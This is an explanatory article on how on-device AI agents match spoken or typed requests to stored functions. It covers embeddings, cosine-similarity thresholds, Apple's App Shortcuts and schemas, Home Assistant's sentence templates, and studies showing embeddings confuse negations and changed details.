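# Wrong matches between user requests and stored functions in on-device AI agents

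## What is an on-device agent that runs stored functions?

An on-device agent is software on a person's own phone, computer or home hub that uses a language model or a smaller model to carry out requests made in ordinary language. Some agents plan every task from scratch, while others compare each request with a fixed set of stored functions and run the closest match. A stored function, also called a macro, is a named, saved sequence of steps that the agent can run again with new details. The whole set is called the function library. This approach is older than today's language models and needs less computation than planning, but its weak point is the comparison. If the agent picks the wrong function, it does something nobody asked for, and the result, such as a sent message or a delivered order, can be hard to undo.

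### From a request to an order

Suppose a user asks an agent to "order 6 of the cheapest yogurts". The agent compares these words with its library and finds a function for ordering from a nearby shop. It sets the function's inputs to six yogurts, the cheapest on offer, and the user's home address. Then it runs the saved steps, which search for shops near the address, search for the item, add it to a cart and place the order. The agent interprets the request only before the first step. After that it behaves like any other script, and none of the four steps checks whether the user wanted groceries.

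*Creating an LLM-based AI-agent* (Ioannis Tzachristas, 2024) explains a design for phones using a slightly longer version of this request that includes cheese. Tzachristas wrote this diploma thesis for the National Technical University of Athens at Huawei's research centre in Munich. The stored function in the example is `ORDER_FROM_NEARBY_MARKET(X, Y)`. X and Y are parameters, the details that the agent fills in for each run. Here X holds the shopping items and Y the address. The steps inside the function are API calls. An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that lets one program operate another, so the agent can place an order through a grocery service's API without anyone opening the service's app.

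In this design, a large language model in the cloud helps write each function. When the user wants something the agent has never done, the agent opens a "training mode". The user describes the goal aloud, and the user and the agent discuss it until they settle on a series of API calls. The agent then saves a new entry with a title, a description and the calls. After that, the task no longer involves the large model. A small model on the phone only has to choose among the saved entries, which Tzachristas describes as "a classification task instead of a generative task".

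The thesis includes a sample library of fifteen functions, among them `TRACK_AND_COMPARE_SPENDING`, `PLAN_TRIP` and `SCHEDULE_MEETING`. Tzachristas pairs each with an invented API call. Nine of the calls only fetch information, so choosing one by mistake wastes a little time. The other six submit something, for example to adjust a thermostat, create a meeting or answer customers on the user's behalf, so a mistaken choice can change something outside the phone.

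### Scores and thresholds

To choose an entry, the agent needs a number for how close the request is to each function. The usual route is through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that produces it has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with a great many dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of these arrows:

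$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{A} \cdot \mathbf{B}}{\|\mathbf{A}\| \, \|\mathbf{B}\|}$$

Here **A** is the embedding of the request and **B** is the embedding of the function's description. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a score of 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

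The agent ranks the functions by score and takes the top one. But some function always comes top, even when the request has nothing to do with any of them. A designer can therefore set a threshold, the lowest score at which the agent accepts a match. Google Cloud's *Intent matching*, a page of documentation for the chatbot-building service Dialogflow, gives the rule in a plain form. If the best-scoring entry reaches the threshold, Dialogflow returns it. If no entry does, Dialogflow uses a fallback, and if the developer has defined no fallback, it matches nothing. (Its scores are confidence values between 0 and 1, not cosines, but the rule is the same.)

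Tzachristas mentions thresholds in a general chapter on choosing APIs, as a way to filter out weak candidates. The chapter on the phone design sets no threshold, so it leaves open what the agent should do when nothing in the library fits. Researchers are still working on this question. *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not* (2026), on a router for 70 Korean and English actions, distinguishes in its title between the search problem of finding the closest function and the separate problem of deciding that this function is not close enough.

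### The case for choosing from a library

Speed is the advantage best supported by measurements. Tzachristas predicted that a local search would be much faster than having a cloud model build the task on the fly, and later measurements make this plausible. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026), a study of a mobile voice assistant with 18 skills, compared language models with simple classifiers that work on embeddings. The classifiers took less than 0.05 milliseconds to pick a skill, plus about 40 milliseconds to compute the embedding, while the language models took 216 to 877 milliseconds. Searching a modest library adds little time. In *Policy-Governed LLM Routing with Intent Matching for Instrument Laboratories* (2026), comparing a student's question with 89 stored entries took 4.7 milliseconds on average, though on a teaching system and not on a phone.

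The classifiers in the voice-assistant study were also more accurate than the language models, but this result applies less well to agents that run stored functions. The study recommends classifiers mainly where developers have labelled training data, meaning past requests paired with the right answer. A function that a user has just defined has a title and a description, but probably no labelled requests.

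The design also has advantages in privacy and cost. Li, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Personal LLM Agents*, surveyed 25 senior engineers, architects and managers at eight companies that make assistants for phones, homes and cars. About 82% were dissatisfied with cloud-only assistants, mainly because of delay, the transfer of personal data and expense. Most of them (88%) preferred to divide the work between device and cloud, which is roughly what Tzachristas proposes. The privacy is only partial, however, because the cloud model takes part whenever the user defines a new function, and the shop needs the delivery address in any case.

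Offline use is similarly limited. Tzachristas states that the agent can run stored functions without a connection as long as the task needs no live data. On a plane without a connection, for example, the agent can match the yogurt request to a stored function but can't order the yogurts.

The argument most relevant to safety is that a library limits what the agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) compares several ways to build an assistant that manages a user's files. A model with unrestricted access to the command line could attempt every task, but it could also accidentally delete many files, even without an attacker. In the paper's action-selector pattern, developers write a set of commands in advance and the model only translates the user's request into them. This makes the assistant less flexible. Most of the work shifts to designing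 the commands, and the assistant loses most of the fuzzy searching that made a language model attractive.

Limiting an agent to stored functions is useful, but it does not ensure that the agent chooses the right one. For example, an agent that can only place and cancel orders could still cancel an order when the user wants to place one.

Tzachristas does not discuss wrong matches. The thesis's list of challenges covers limited computing power, storage and battery, the danger of data breaches, compatibility with existing software, and the difficulty of setup and updates. The closing discussion includes the remark that predetermined tasks "may not extend to all possible applications", but does not address what the agent does when a request falls outside them. Tzachristas considers the proof of concept, run on 100 generated requests, a success. The lack of any discussion of wrong matches is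 a large omission because the design replaces planning with choosing a stored function, so everything depends on that choice.

### Relatives in everyday products

Many people already use assistants similar to this design. According to a survey by Li and colleagues, most commercial assistants work from templates. A template holds a description of the task, example requests, the parameters it accepts and the steps to run, and the assistant maps each command to the most relevant template. Developers write most templates, though some systems let users assemble their own or demonstrate the steps once for later replay. Li and colleagues consider templates reliable because the steps are "deterministic and carefully programmed". In the thesis, a user and a cloud model put the steps together in conversation, so the steps are less certain to be carefully programmed.

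Apple's version is the App Shortcut, which links an app's action to a title, an image, the spoken phrases that should run it and sometimes preset parameters, according to Apple's *App Shortcuts*. Up to iOS 16, Siri recognised only the exact phrases that a developer had written. In Apple's 2023 talk *Spotlight your app with App Shortcuts*, an engineering manager announced that iOS 17 would also accept similar phrases, using an on-device "Semantic Similarity Index". In the 2026 forum thread *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?*, an Apple engineer says that flexible matching is on by default, but another participant replies that the phrases must still be exact.

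Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes a function library for Android. Apps declare functions such as `createTask(title, dueDateTime, location)` with a description of each, Android indexes them, and an agent such as Gemini selects one and runs it on the device. As of May 2026, the Gemini integration was in private preview. AppFunctions fits the idea of an agent that runs stored functions more loosely, because the agent can also chain functions from several apps, which requires some planning.

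Home Assistant, a home-automation system, is stricter than any of these because its built-in matcher accepts only sentences that fit its stored patterns. Home Assistant's *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* (2025) describes a setting that makes the system try this matcher first and pass a request to a language model only if the matcher fails.

### Four ways to go wrong

All of these systems are open to the same four errors, which the yogurt request can illustrate.

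| Error | Example | Does a function run? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | The agent repeats last week's grocery order | Yes |
| Right function, wrong parameters | The agent orders 6 crates, or sends the yogurts to an old address | Yes |
| Function run for an out-of-library request | The library has no function for ordering food, and the agent runs a meal planner | Yes |
| Missed match | The ordering function exists, but its score is below the threshold | No |

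Apple gave an example of a wrong match in the 2023 talk. An imaginary to-do app called Demo has a shortcut that summarises a list. The request "Send a Demo summary to my grocery store" might trigger it, although the user wants to send something. This is a wrong function if another app on the phone could have sent the summary, and an out-of-library request otherwise. The harm is slight because the user only hears a summary. It would be worse if the user asked for a summary and the phone sent one to a shop.

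An agent can choose the right function and still get its parameters wrong. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a phone that produces both the function's name and its parameters. After extra training, the model named the right function every time across fifteen kinds of request, but only 76.5% of its calls were entirely correct. The scoring required an exact match, so some of the failures may have been harmless differences in wording.

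Users can easily make requests that no stored function covers. The fifteen sample functions in the thesis do not include the grocery function from its main example. With that library, the yogurt request has no right answer, and the nearest entry is probably `PLAN_MEALS`. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) measures how often models make calls when no correct one exists, using two real home installations. Its test requests include devices that the home does not have, some with plausible names, and it reports the share of impossible requests that still trigger at least one call on the hardware. A model that never does anything gets a perfect score on this measure, so the figure means little without the model's accuracy on requests it should carry out.

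When an agent misses a match between a request and a stored function, it runs nothing. In Apple's demonstration, "Give me the summary of the shopping list with Demo" worked, but the same sentence with "gist" in place of "summary" found no match. Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist* warns that a small change in wording can cause this, and that the user will then hear "Sorry, I couldn't understand that". Usually this is only an inconvenience because the user can rephrase, but it is more serious for someone who cannot get up to lock the front door by hand.

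Li and colleagues note that people easily give up on an assistant after several failed attempts, so even failures that are only inconvenient give companies a reason to match requests more loosely. But looser matching also makes an assistant more likely to run a function the user didn't ask for. When Apple relaxed Siri's matching in 2023, it also gave developers a way to list "negative phrases", which are requests that resemble a shortcut's phrases but must not run it.

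## How is a request matched to a stored function?

The simplest way to match a request to a stored function takes seven steps. The agent embeds the description of every function in the library, embeds the request, computes the similarities, picks the function with the highest score, compares that score with a threshold, fills in the parameters and runs the calls. Most of these steps lose some information, which can cause a wrong match if that information mattered. Apple and Home Assistant use more elaborate matchers, but the purpose of their additions is easier to understand with the basic procedure in mind.

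### The seven steps

Suppose a library holds three functions and the user says "cancel my grocery order". The agent embedded each function's description when someone added or last edited the function, and stored the result. The embeddings in this example are made-up lists of three numbers, but real ones usually contain hundreds.

| Stored function | Embedding |
|---|---|
| `ORDER_GROCERIES` | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) |
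| `PLAY_MUSIC` | (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) |
| `SEND_EMAIL` | (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) |

The embedding model takes only the function's description as input, not the API calls that the function will run. If the description is vague or out of date, the embedding will be too. Unless the description mentions spending money, the embedding won't record that `ORDER_GROCERIES` does so and `PLAY_MUSIC` doesn't.

Next, the same model embeds the request as (0.8, 0.1, 0.6). The list has the same length however long the sentence is, so the same three numbers have to represent "cancel", the most important word here, along with "grocery" and "order". The list also leaves out everything the user did not say, such as the time of day, the app on the screen or the order the user placed ten minutes ago.

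The third step is to compute the cosine similarity between the request and each function. For `ORDER_GROCERIES` it is:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{1.01} \times \sqrt{0.98}} = \frac{0.97}{0.995} \approx 0.97$$

The same calculation gives 0.25 for `PLAY_MUSIC` and 0.75 for `SEND_EMAIL`. Many systems first normalise the embeddings by dividing each list by the length of its arrow, so that every arrow has length 1. The top of the fraction then equals the cosine. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (2025) applies this method to an agent's stored plans and searches them with FAISS, an open-source library from Facebook that can handle billions of vectors. The search reduces each comparison to one number. The request and `ORDER_GROCERIES` both involve groceries but differ in what to do with the order, and the score of 0.97 combines this similarity and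 this difference.

`ORDER_GROCERIES` has the highest score, so the agent selects it and discards the other functions and their scores. The agent then compares its score, 0.97, with the threshold. If the designer has set the threshold at 0.8, the match passes.

To fill in the parameters, the agent searches the user's request only for the details that the chosen function needs, such as items and an address. No parameter of `ORDER_GROCERIES` corresponds to "cancel", so the agent ignores the word. The request doesn't name any items either, so the agent might have to ask "What would you like to order?", which would reveal its mistake to the user. But if the function has a preset list, such as last week's shopping, the agent has no reason to ask.

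In the general pipeline that Tzachristas describes, which is separate from the phone design, the model instead extracts both the desired action and the parameters from the request before it selects an API. With this order, the model at least extracts "cancel" as the action before selection begins.

Finally, the agent runs the calls, which place a new grocery order although the user wanted to cancel one. The shop's API still reports success because it receives the items and the address but not the user's sentence. The success message only means that the shop accepted the order.

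### Why some function always wins

The fourth and fifth steps fit in one line. Let *r* be the embedding of the request, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ the embeddings of the functions and τ the threshold:

$$f^{*} = \arg\max_{i} \; \cos(r, f_i), \qquad \text{run } f^{*} \text{ only if } \cos(r, f^{*}) \geq \tau$$

The first half of the procedure picks the function with the highest score, so it returns a function even for a string of nonsense. Only the second half can return nothing, so the threshold is the procedure's only protection against out-of-library requests.

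"Cancel my grocery order" is an out-of-library request because none of the three functions cancels anything, but its score is high enough to pass the threshold. Two more requests, again with made-up embeddings, show that a single threshold can do little to prevent such matches.

| Request | Embedding | `ORDER_GROCERIES` | `PLAY_MUSIC` | `SEND_EMAIL` | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my grocery order" | (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Places an order |
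| "Get me some milk and eggs" | (0.7, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Places an order |
| "Open the garage door" | (0.6, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.47 | Runs nothing |

The threshold correctly rejects the garage door request. The best match, `PLAY_MUSIC`, scores 0.78, which is just too low, but with a threshold of 0.75 the agent would have started playing music. To reject the cancellation request, the designer would have to raise the threshold to about 0.98, and the agent would then also reject the request for milk and eggs. No threshold lets the agent accept the request for milk and eggs and reject the cancellation request, because the wrong match has the higher score.

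As the library grows, a fixed threshold lets through more out-of-library requests. Adding a function can raise a request's top score but never lower it, so some requests that used to fall short will pass because they happen to resemble the new function. The new function also lets the agent fulfil requests that it had to refuse before, so this drawback is not a reason to avoid adding functions.

### Apple's phrases and schemas

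Apple's App Shortcuts narrow the choice before any comparison. Apple told developers in the 2023 talk that every phrase must contain the app's name or a synonym for it. An app can have at most ten shortcuts and 1,000 phrases. Each combination of parameter values counts as a separate phrase, so a phrase with one parameter that has ten possible values counts as ten. When a user says "Summarize my groceries list with Demo", the name Demo leaves at most ten candidate shortcuts. "Open the garage door" names no app, so it should not trigger any shortcut.

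The parameter values also come from a fixed list, which the app supplies in advance. For example, a to-do app supplies the names of the user's lists and has to update them whenever the user adds, deletes or renames a to-do list. A phrase cannot include an open-ended value, such as the X in "Search my app for X". An Apple engineer in the forum thread *Semantic Voice Search and Natural Language Parameter Resolution* describes a workaround in which Siri asks for the value in a second turn and passes the whole answer to the app. With a shopping app, a user could start an order with a phrase and name the yogurts they want when Siri asks.

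Flexible matching, which lets Siri accept similar phrases, relies on the Semantic Similarity Index. Apple's programming tool Xcode generates this index when the developer builds the app, much as the agent in the example embeds its function descriptions ahead of time. Siri, however, compares the request with sample phrases instead of a description of what the function does. The talk does not explain how Siri measures similarity. Developers can switch flexible matching off, but Apple mentions no adjustable threshold.

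Developers can adjust the list of phrases. A preview tool in Xcode shows which shortcut, if any, a typed phrase would trigger. In the demonstration where "gist" had no match, the engineer added the phrase to the list and rebuilt the app, and the phrase then worked.

Negative phrases correct the opposite error, in which a request triggers the app by mistake. Apple's documentation describes them as an app-level "negative training set" meant to bypass the app completely. The word "training" suggests that Siri also avoids requests that resemble the listed ones, although Apple does not say how close the resemblance must be. Taken literally, "app-level" means that a negative phrase blocks every function in the app. If a grocery app lists "Cancel my order" plus its own name to keep Siri from placing an order, that phrase can't run the app's cancelling function either. Negative phrases would then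 be useful for requests that the app cannot fulfil at all, but not for telling two of its functions apart. They also tend to be added late, because Apple advises developers to add them only after finding a phrase that wrongly triggers the app.

The Siri that Apple presented in 2026 can also find actions through app schemas, which are ready-made definitions of common actions and kinds of content. Apple introduces them in *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026). The developer of a messaging app, for instance, adopts the `sendMessage` schema and connects it to the app's own code for sending. Siri already has a definition of what this action does, which parameters it takes and how people ask for it, so users don't have to memorise a phrase. Divya Ravi, an iOS engineer, writes in the forum thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence* that Siri discovers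 schema-based actions "semantically" and that the limit of ten does not apply to them. Apple's sessions don't explain how Siri ranks one action against another, but the process is probably more complicated than picking the action with the highest cosine similarity, because a language model interprets the request.

Apple describes in more detail how Siri matches parameters. Apple uses the term "entity" for a piece of an app's content, such as a contact, a message or a playlist. Apps add their entities to a semantic index, which Siri searches by meaning. In Apple's sample app UnicornChat, Siri can respond to "Show the messages with Flare about movies" by finding messages that mention film titles. If content changes too often to be indexed or is stored on a server, Siri can pass the user's words to the app, which does its own search.

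When Siri is not confident which entity the user means, it asks the user to pick one, according to the engineer in *Semantic Voice Search and Natural Language Parameter Resolution*. An answer in another thread, *Disambiguation when multiple entities match*, says the system handles this, not the individual app. Apple (2026), in *Explore advanced App Intents features for Siri and Apple Intelligence*, gives contacts with similar names as an example of this ambiguity. The session also explains how an app can report what people do in it, so that Siri may infer which app someone normally uses to message a particular friend. Siri can also use what is on the screen to work out what "this message" refers to. A matcher that compares only the words of a request has no access to past app use or screen content.

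In these accounts, Siri is unsure about the entity and not about the action. If a user wants to read Mary's last message and Siri has chosen to send one, asking "Which Mary?" will not correct the choice, though the question may alert the user. (Siri can also ask for confirmation before some actions with side effects.)

Apple (2026), in the summary of its *Apple Intelligence Group Lab*, says it uses fixed schemas instead of letting apps describe their abilities freely because schemas make Siri more consistent, private and predictable. But fixed schemas leave many apps out. One participant in *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence* has an app that controls a loudspeaker and wants Siri to understand "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4", and calls the lack of a suitable schema a serious limitation. Going by Ravi's answer, such an app would have to use phrase-based App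 Shortcuts to run the action.

At the group lab, Apple's engineers advised developers to adopt schemas that fit only partly, as long as this doesn't force an app into a type that doesn't suit it. This lets Siri handle more requests, but it could also produce wrong matches, because Siri would treat a function that only resembles a standard action as if it were that action.

If an app adopts `sendMessage` without the related `draftMessage`, Xcode reports an error and offers to generate the missing part. A similar check could have warned the developer in the grocery example that the library had a function for ordering but none for cancelling.

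Matching also depends on the device, so a sentence that works on a phone may fail on a watch. The new Siri does not run on the HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, though App Shortcuts still work there. In 2023, the Apple Watch accepted only exact phrases.

### Home Assistant's templates

Home Assistant began with strict matching and no embeddings. Home Assistant's *Year of the Voice* (2023) announced its assistant, Assist, and a collection of sentence templates that 112 volunteers had helped write in the first month. A program called Hassil compares each command with the templates. Home Assistant's *HassIL* explains the notation. In `turn on [the] {name}`, the square brackets mark an optional word, and the curly brackets mark a slot, which Hassil fills from a list such as the names of the user's devices. Hassil therefore chooses the function and fills in its parameters in the same step.

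A command either fits a template or does not, so there is no score or threshold. Every word has to fit, apart from a few that Hassil may skip. A template for `order [my] groceries` could not accept "cancel my grocery order", because it has no place for "cancel". The strict matcher is therefore better than the embeddings at rejecting this kind of wrong match, and it uses far less computation.

The same strictness makes Hassil miss reasonable requests. The template `set lights to (red|green|blue)` does not accept "red lights". If a timer template allows 10 to 100 seconds in steps of ten, Hassil does not recognise "start timer for 11 seconds".

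Other misses come from how people set up their homes. According to Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist*, Assist uses a device's type to decide which verbs apply to it, so a user cannot ask it to open the main valve if Home Assistant lists the valve as a switch. In the forum thread *Sorry, there is no device named TV* (2025), a user reports that "Turn on the TV" stopped working that November for a television connected through a switch. Assist used to reply that it had turned on the switch, but now it answered that no device had that name, even after the user renamed the switch "TV".

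Strict templates rule out approximate matches, but they can still cause wrong matches when the people who write them make mistakes. Another user, in *Wrong intent recognised in Assist*, asked for the living-room lights and got the heating and cooling system instead. A second participant thought this was a known bug and pointed to a correction in the shared collection of commands.

### Looser matching without embeddings

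To reduce misses, Home Assistant added a "fuzzy matcher" in its September 2025 release. Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 11* (2025), published that October, describes it as much better at handling extra words and alternative phrasings. At first it worked only in English.

Hassil's *Fuzzy Matching* explains the method, which relies on how often words occur together. Hassil uses the existing templates as training material and builds a separate statistical model for each action. The model holds the probabilities of groups of up to four words, such as "set lights" or "set lights to". The documentation follows the command "set office lights to 50" through the process:

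1. Hassil lists the possible interpretations. "Office lights" may be the name of a device, or "office" may be a room and "lights" a type of device. The number may be a brightness, a temperature or a position.
2. It removes the interpretations that make no sense. Only valves and covers, such as blinds, have a position, so 50 cannot be the position of a light.
3. It scores the rest with the word models. The interpretation with a temperature does badly because the word "lights" never occurs in the templates for setting a temperature. Hassil increases this penalty if the word is common in the templates for other actions.
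4. Two interpretations remain, both of which set a brightness. Hassil prefers the one that uses a device's name, and sets "office lights" to 50.

The penalty in the third step uses information that a cosine similarity score does not show. If the library had a function for cancelling timers, the word "cancel" would carry a large penalty for the ordering function. The penalty would be smaller if no function in the library involved cancelling, but it would still apply because the word would be unfamiliar.

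Hassil also treats some commands as unmatched even when one interpretation has the highest score. It does this when interpretations from two different actions have very similar scores, or when the command is only the name of a device. Without these rules, "garage door", "the garage door" and "garage door the" could do different things. The rule about similar scores would not have helped with the grocery order, where the second-highest score was much lower.

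Developers had to correct some wrong matches by hand. Home Assistant uses the same action, `HassTurnOn`, to turn on lights and to open covers, so the request "open the office lights" might have turned the lights on. The developers trained a separate model for covers to prevent this.

OHF-Voice's *Sentence Transformers Agent*, a prototype from the developers of Home Assistant's voice software, tries templates first. If they fail, it uses embeddings to compare the command with a few example sentences for each function. The developers warn that without care, nonsensical or ambiguous commands could match by accident. Before running anything, the agent also checks that the action is possible, for example by looking up the room. Such checks would stop an order to a nonexistent shop, but they wouldn't detect that the user doesn't want the order.

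### Fewer phrases and fewer devices

With OHF-Voice's *Speech-to-Phrase*, Home Assistant restricts the choice even earlier, while it turns speech into text. Speech-to-Phrase only works out which of its known phrases the user said, whereas an ordinary speech recogniser tries to write down whatever it hears. It generates these phrases from the sentence templates and the names of the user's devices and rooms. Choosing from known phrases is fast, and Home Assistant reports 150 milliseconds per command on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small and cheap computer. However, Speech-to-Phrase can't handle commands with free wording, such as adding arbitrary items to a shopping list.

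Speech recognition can also return a match when no known phrase fits. A recogniser that can produce only known phrases needs a way to reject unfamiliar speech. Otherwise, it may turn a request for a function outside the library into a valid command and pass it to the matcher with no sign of the error. A further layer corrects small errors, such as missing or repeated words, which helps with mumbled commands but also moves the result closer to a known phrase.

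Users can shorten the list of candidates themselves, because Assist can access only the devices they choose to expose. Home Assistant recommends exposing as few as possible, to make requests faster and, for those who use a language model, cheaper. This probably also improves accuracy, because Assist can't wrongly choose a device it can't access. The same guidance recommends giving devices names that people would say, unlike "Tuya Light Controller 0E54B1 Light 1".

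### Strict and flexible matching compared

When Apple and Home Assistant loosened their strict matching, each also added a way to refuse a match. Apple added negative phrases, and Home Assistant added the rule about close scores. This fits the general pattern that strict templates tend to miss valid requests and flexible matching tends to accept wrong matches. The evidence for how large either problem is remains weak, because it comes from developers' examples and a few user complaints.

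A negative phrase depends on a developer having already noticed a particular mistake, while Hassil applies its rule to every command, including those nobody foresaw. But the rule works only when two actions compete. If a request has only one strong candidate and it is wrong, the request passes, even though a negative phrase could have stopped it.

The prototype tries strict templates first and a flexible matcher second, which seems to offer the advantages of both. Common commands never reach the flexible matcher, so it has fewer chances to get them wrong. But the requests that do reach it are not typical. If 85 of 100 requests fit a template, 10 describe an existing function in unexpected words and 5 need a function that the library lacks, then out-of-library requests make up 5% of the total but a third of the 15 that reach the flexible matcher. A designer who chose the threshold by testing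 the flexible matcher on all 100 would underestimate the share of requests it should reject in use.

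## Why can similar requests need different functions?

In the grocery example, a request to cancel an order scored 0.97 against the function that places one. Those embeddings were made up, but real embedding models give similar results. They are trained to give similar embeddings to texts about the same thing, while an agent has to match each request to the function that should run. Requests about the same thing usually need the same function, which is why matching by embedding works. The exceptions follow a few patterns, and raising the threshold can't fix most of them.

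### What embeddings learn

An embedding model learns from examples of texts that belong together, so what it learns depends on what counts as related. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the 0-to-1 scale that people use to grade sentence pairs for a common benchmark. A pair gets 0 if the topics differ, 0.2 if only the topic is the same, 0.6 if the sentences are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and 1 if they mean the same. Cao criticizes the scale for mostly measuring topic and leaving out negation. "Check my email" and "send my email" would get partial credit for sharing a topic, even though an agent has to run a different function for each.

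Opposites are a particular problem because models learn what words mean from the words around them. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". "Hot" and "cold" appear in nearly identical sentences, so standard models place them close together.

Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it in new words changes nearly all of it. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured this as word overlap, the words two texts share divided by all the words in either. Reversed instructions had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful rewrites about 0.06. A score that mainly follows wording will therefore often rank the reversal above the faithful rewrite.

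Most of the tests below compare pairs of sentences. This resembles a matcher that stores example phrases, as Siri does, more than one that stores function descriptions. Descriptions share fewer words with requests, so the effect may be weaker in matchers that use them.

### Different verbs and opposite requests

"Check my email" and "send my email" have the same object, so the agent has to choose between two functions based on the verb alone. "Lock the back door" and "unlock the back door" differ by only two letters. Negated requests are even harder, because the right response to "don't turn on the heating" is to run no function, and the library has no entry for that.

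Negation is the best-measured of these cases. Cao took sentence pairs that people had already graded for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, so that "The horse is white" became "The horse is not white". The test was whether the first sentence scored closer to its own negation or to its partner in the pair. Cao ran it on eight recent embedding models and two baselines, with these average results:

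| How similar people rated the pair | Share of cases where the negation scored closer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (very different) | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly similar) | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 (very similar) | 23% |

The first row shows only a minor failure, since a sentence and its negation share a topic. The third row is more worrying for an agent, because a flat contradiction scored higher than a good paraphrase almost a quarter of the time. In one of Cao's examples, people rated the similarity between "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and a paraphrase at 0.96. Eight of nine models scored the negated sentence higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar case, in which adding "very well" to a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96 and negating the sentence gave 0.98.

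Frias tested a guard in one production system that compared rewritten instructions with the originals and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. The guard approved all 15 faithful rewrites, but it also approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. The lowest score among those 56 was 0.832, and changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608. The guard was worse at ranking rewrites that changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should" than at ranking those that involved negation.

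Despite these results, some embeddings do contain information about negation. Frias also built 80 sentence pairs in which reversals and faithful rewrites had matching word overlap. On these pairs, the two strongest of nine model configurations ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The configuration in the production system did no better than chance. The test had only ten pairs for each combination and a single annotator, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between models is large.

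Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result from much more data in *ALEE*. They made a small change to an English sentence and checked whether a model scored the original or the changed version closer to a translation of the original. The two English sentences have nearly the same words, so wording alone can't show which one matches. Across more than 275 languages, negation was the easiest change to detect. Antonyms and swapped roles, as in "forward Mary's message to John" and "forward John's message to Mary", were harder. Averaged over all types of change, the small model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored the original closer 69% of the time, and an older model, LaBSE, did so 88% of the time. Many of the languages are rare, which lowers the averages, so an English-speaking user would probably see fewer errors.

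Together, the tests suggest that models do register negation and opposites, but that differences in wording often outweigh them. If a library has entries for both "turn on the heating" and "turn off the heating", their wording is so similar that the small difference in meaning can be enough to select the right one. If the library has only "turn on the heating", a request to turn it off may be matched to that entry because no other entry is closer.

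### Different details in the same sentence

"Heat the bedroom" and "heat the bathroom" differ only in the room. Whether they need different functions depends on the library's design. If one heating function takes the room as a parameter, both requests should match it, and their similarity helps. If the user recorded a function for the bedroom alone, the bathroom request will probably run it and heat the wrong room.

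*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) measured how little a changed detail affects similarity scores. Each of 8,327 test cases had an original text, a copy with one altered fact (beryllium in place of magnesium, for instance) and a rewrite that kept all the facts. A small embedding model scored the altered copy as closer to the original than the rewrite was in 99.58% of cases. This figure exaggerates the problem for short commands, because the rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, and longer rewrites scored worse. But the rewrites' length does not explain why the altered copies had an average similarity of 0.99 to the originals.

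Timing can change which function a request needs. "Turn off the heating" needs a function that acts now, while "turn off the heating at eleven" needs one that schedules the action. Timing can also matter when the wording is identical, since "what did I spend yesterday?" has a different answer every day.

The most detailed study of both problems comes from industrial maintenance. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (Merchant, Bhure and colleagues, 2026), from Columbia University and IBM, describes an agent that answers engineers' questions about equipment such as chillers, the machines that cool large buildings. Planning and tool calls took 34 seconds for a typical answer, so the researchers added a semantic cache, which reuses an old answer when a new request has a similar embedding. Questions about the efficiency sensors on Chiller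 6 and Chiller 9 have similar embeddings, but they need different tool calls and have different answers. Questions of this kind can have similarity scores above 0.95.

A stored question in the cache needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with the new question to become a candidate. A second model then scored the two questions together, and the pair needed a score of at least 0.92 to match.

For the test, the researchers stored answers to paraphrases of 20 questions. They then had a language model write 80 new paraphrases, 48 of the stored questions and 32 of other questions. The cache should have reused an answer for the 48 and declined the 32. The published rates correspond to these counts:

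| | Cache reused an answer | Cache declined |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of a stored question (48) | 27 | 21 |
| Paraphrase of another question (32) | 9 | 23 |

Of the cache's 36 reuses, 27 were correct, a precision of 0.75. It caught 27 of the 48 reusable questions, a recall of 0.56.

The labels are imprecise. The researchers counted a reuse as correct if the new question came from one of the 20 stored questions, and did not check the answer itself. If a question about Chiller 6 came from the stored set but the cache returned the answer for Chiller 9, the reuse would still be labeled correct. A language model may also have changed the meaning of some questions when paraphrasing them. The sample is also small, with 9 errors in 36 reuses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 41% for the error share. The real uncertainty is larger because paraphrases of the same question are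 not independent.

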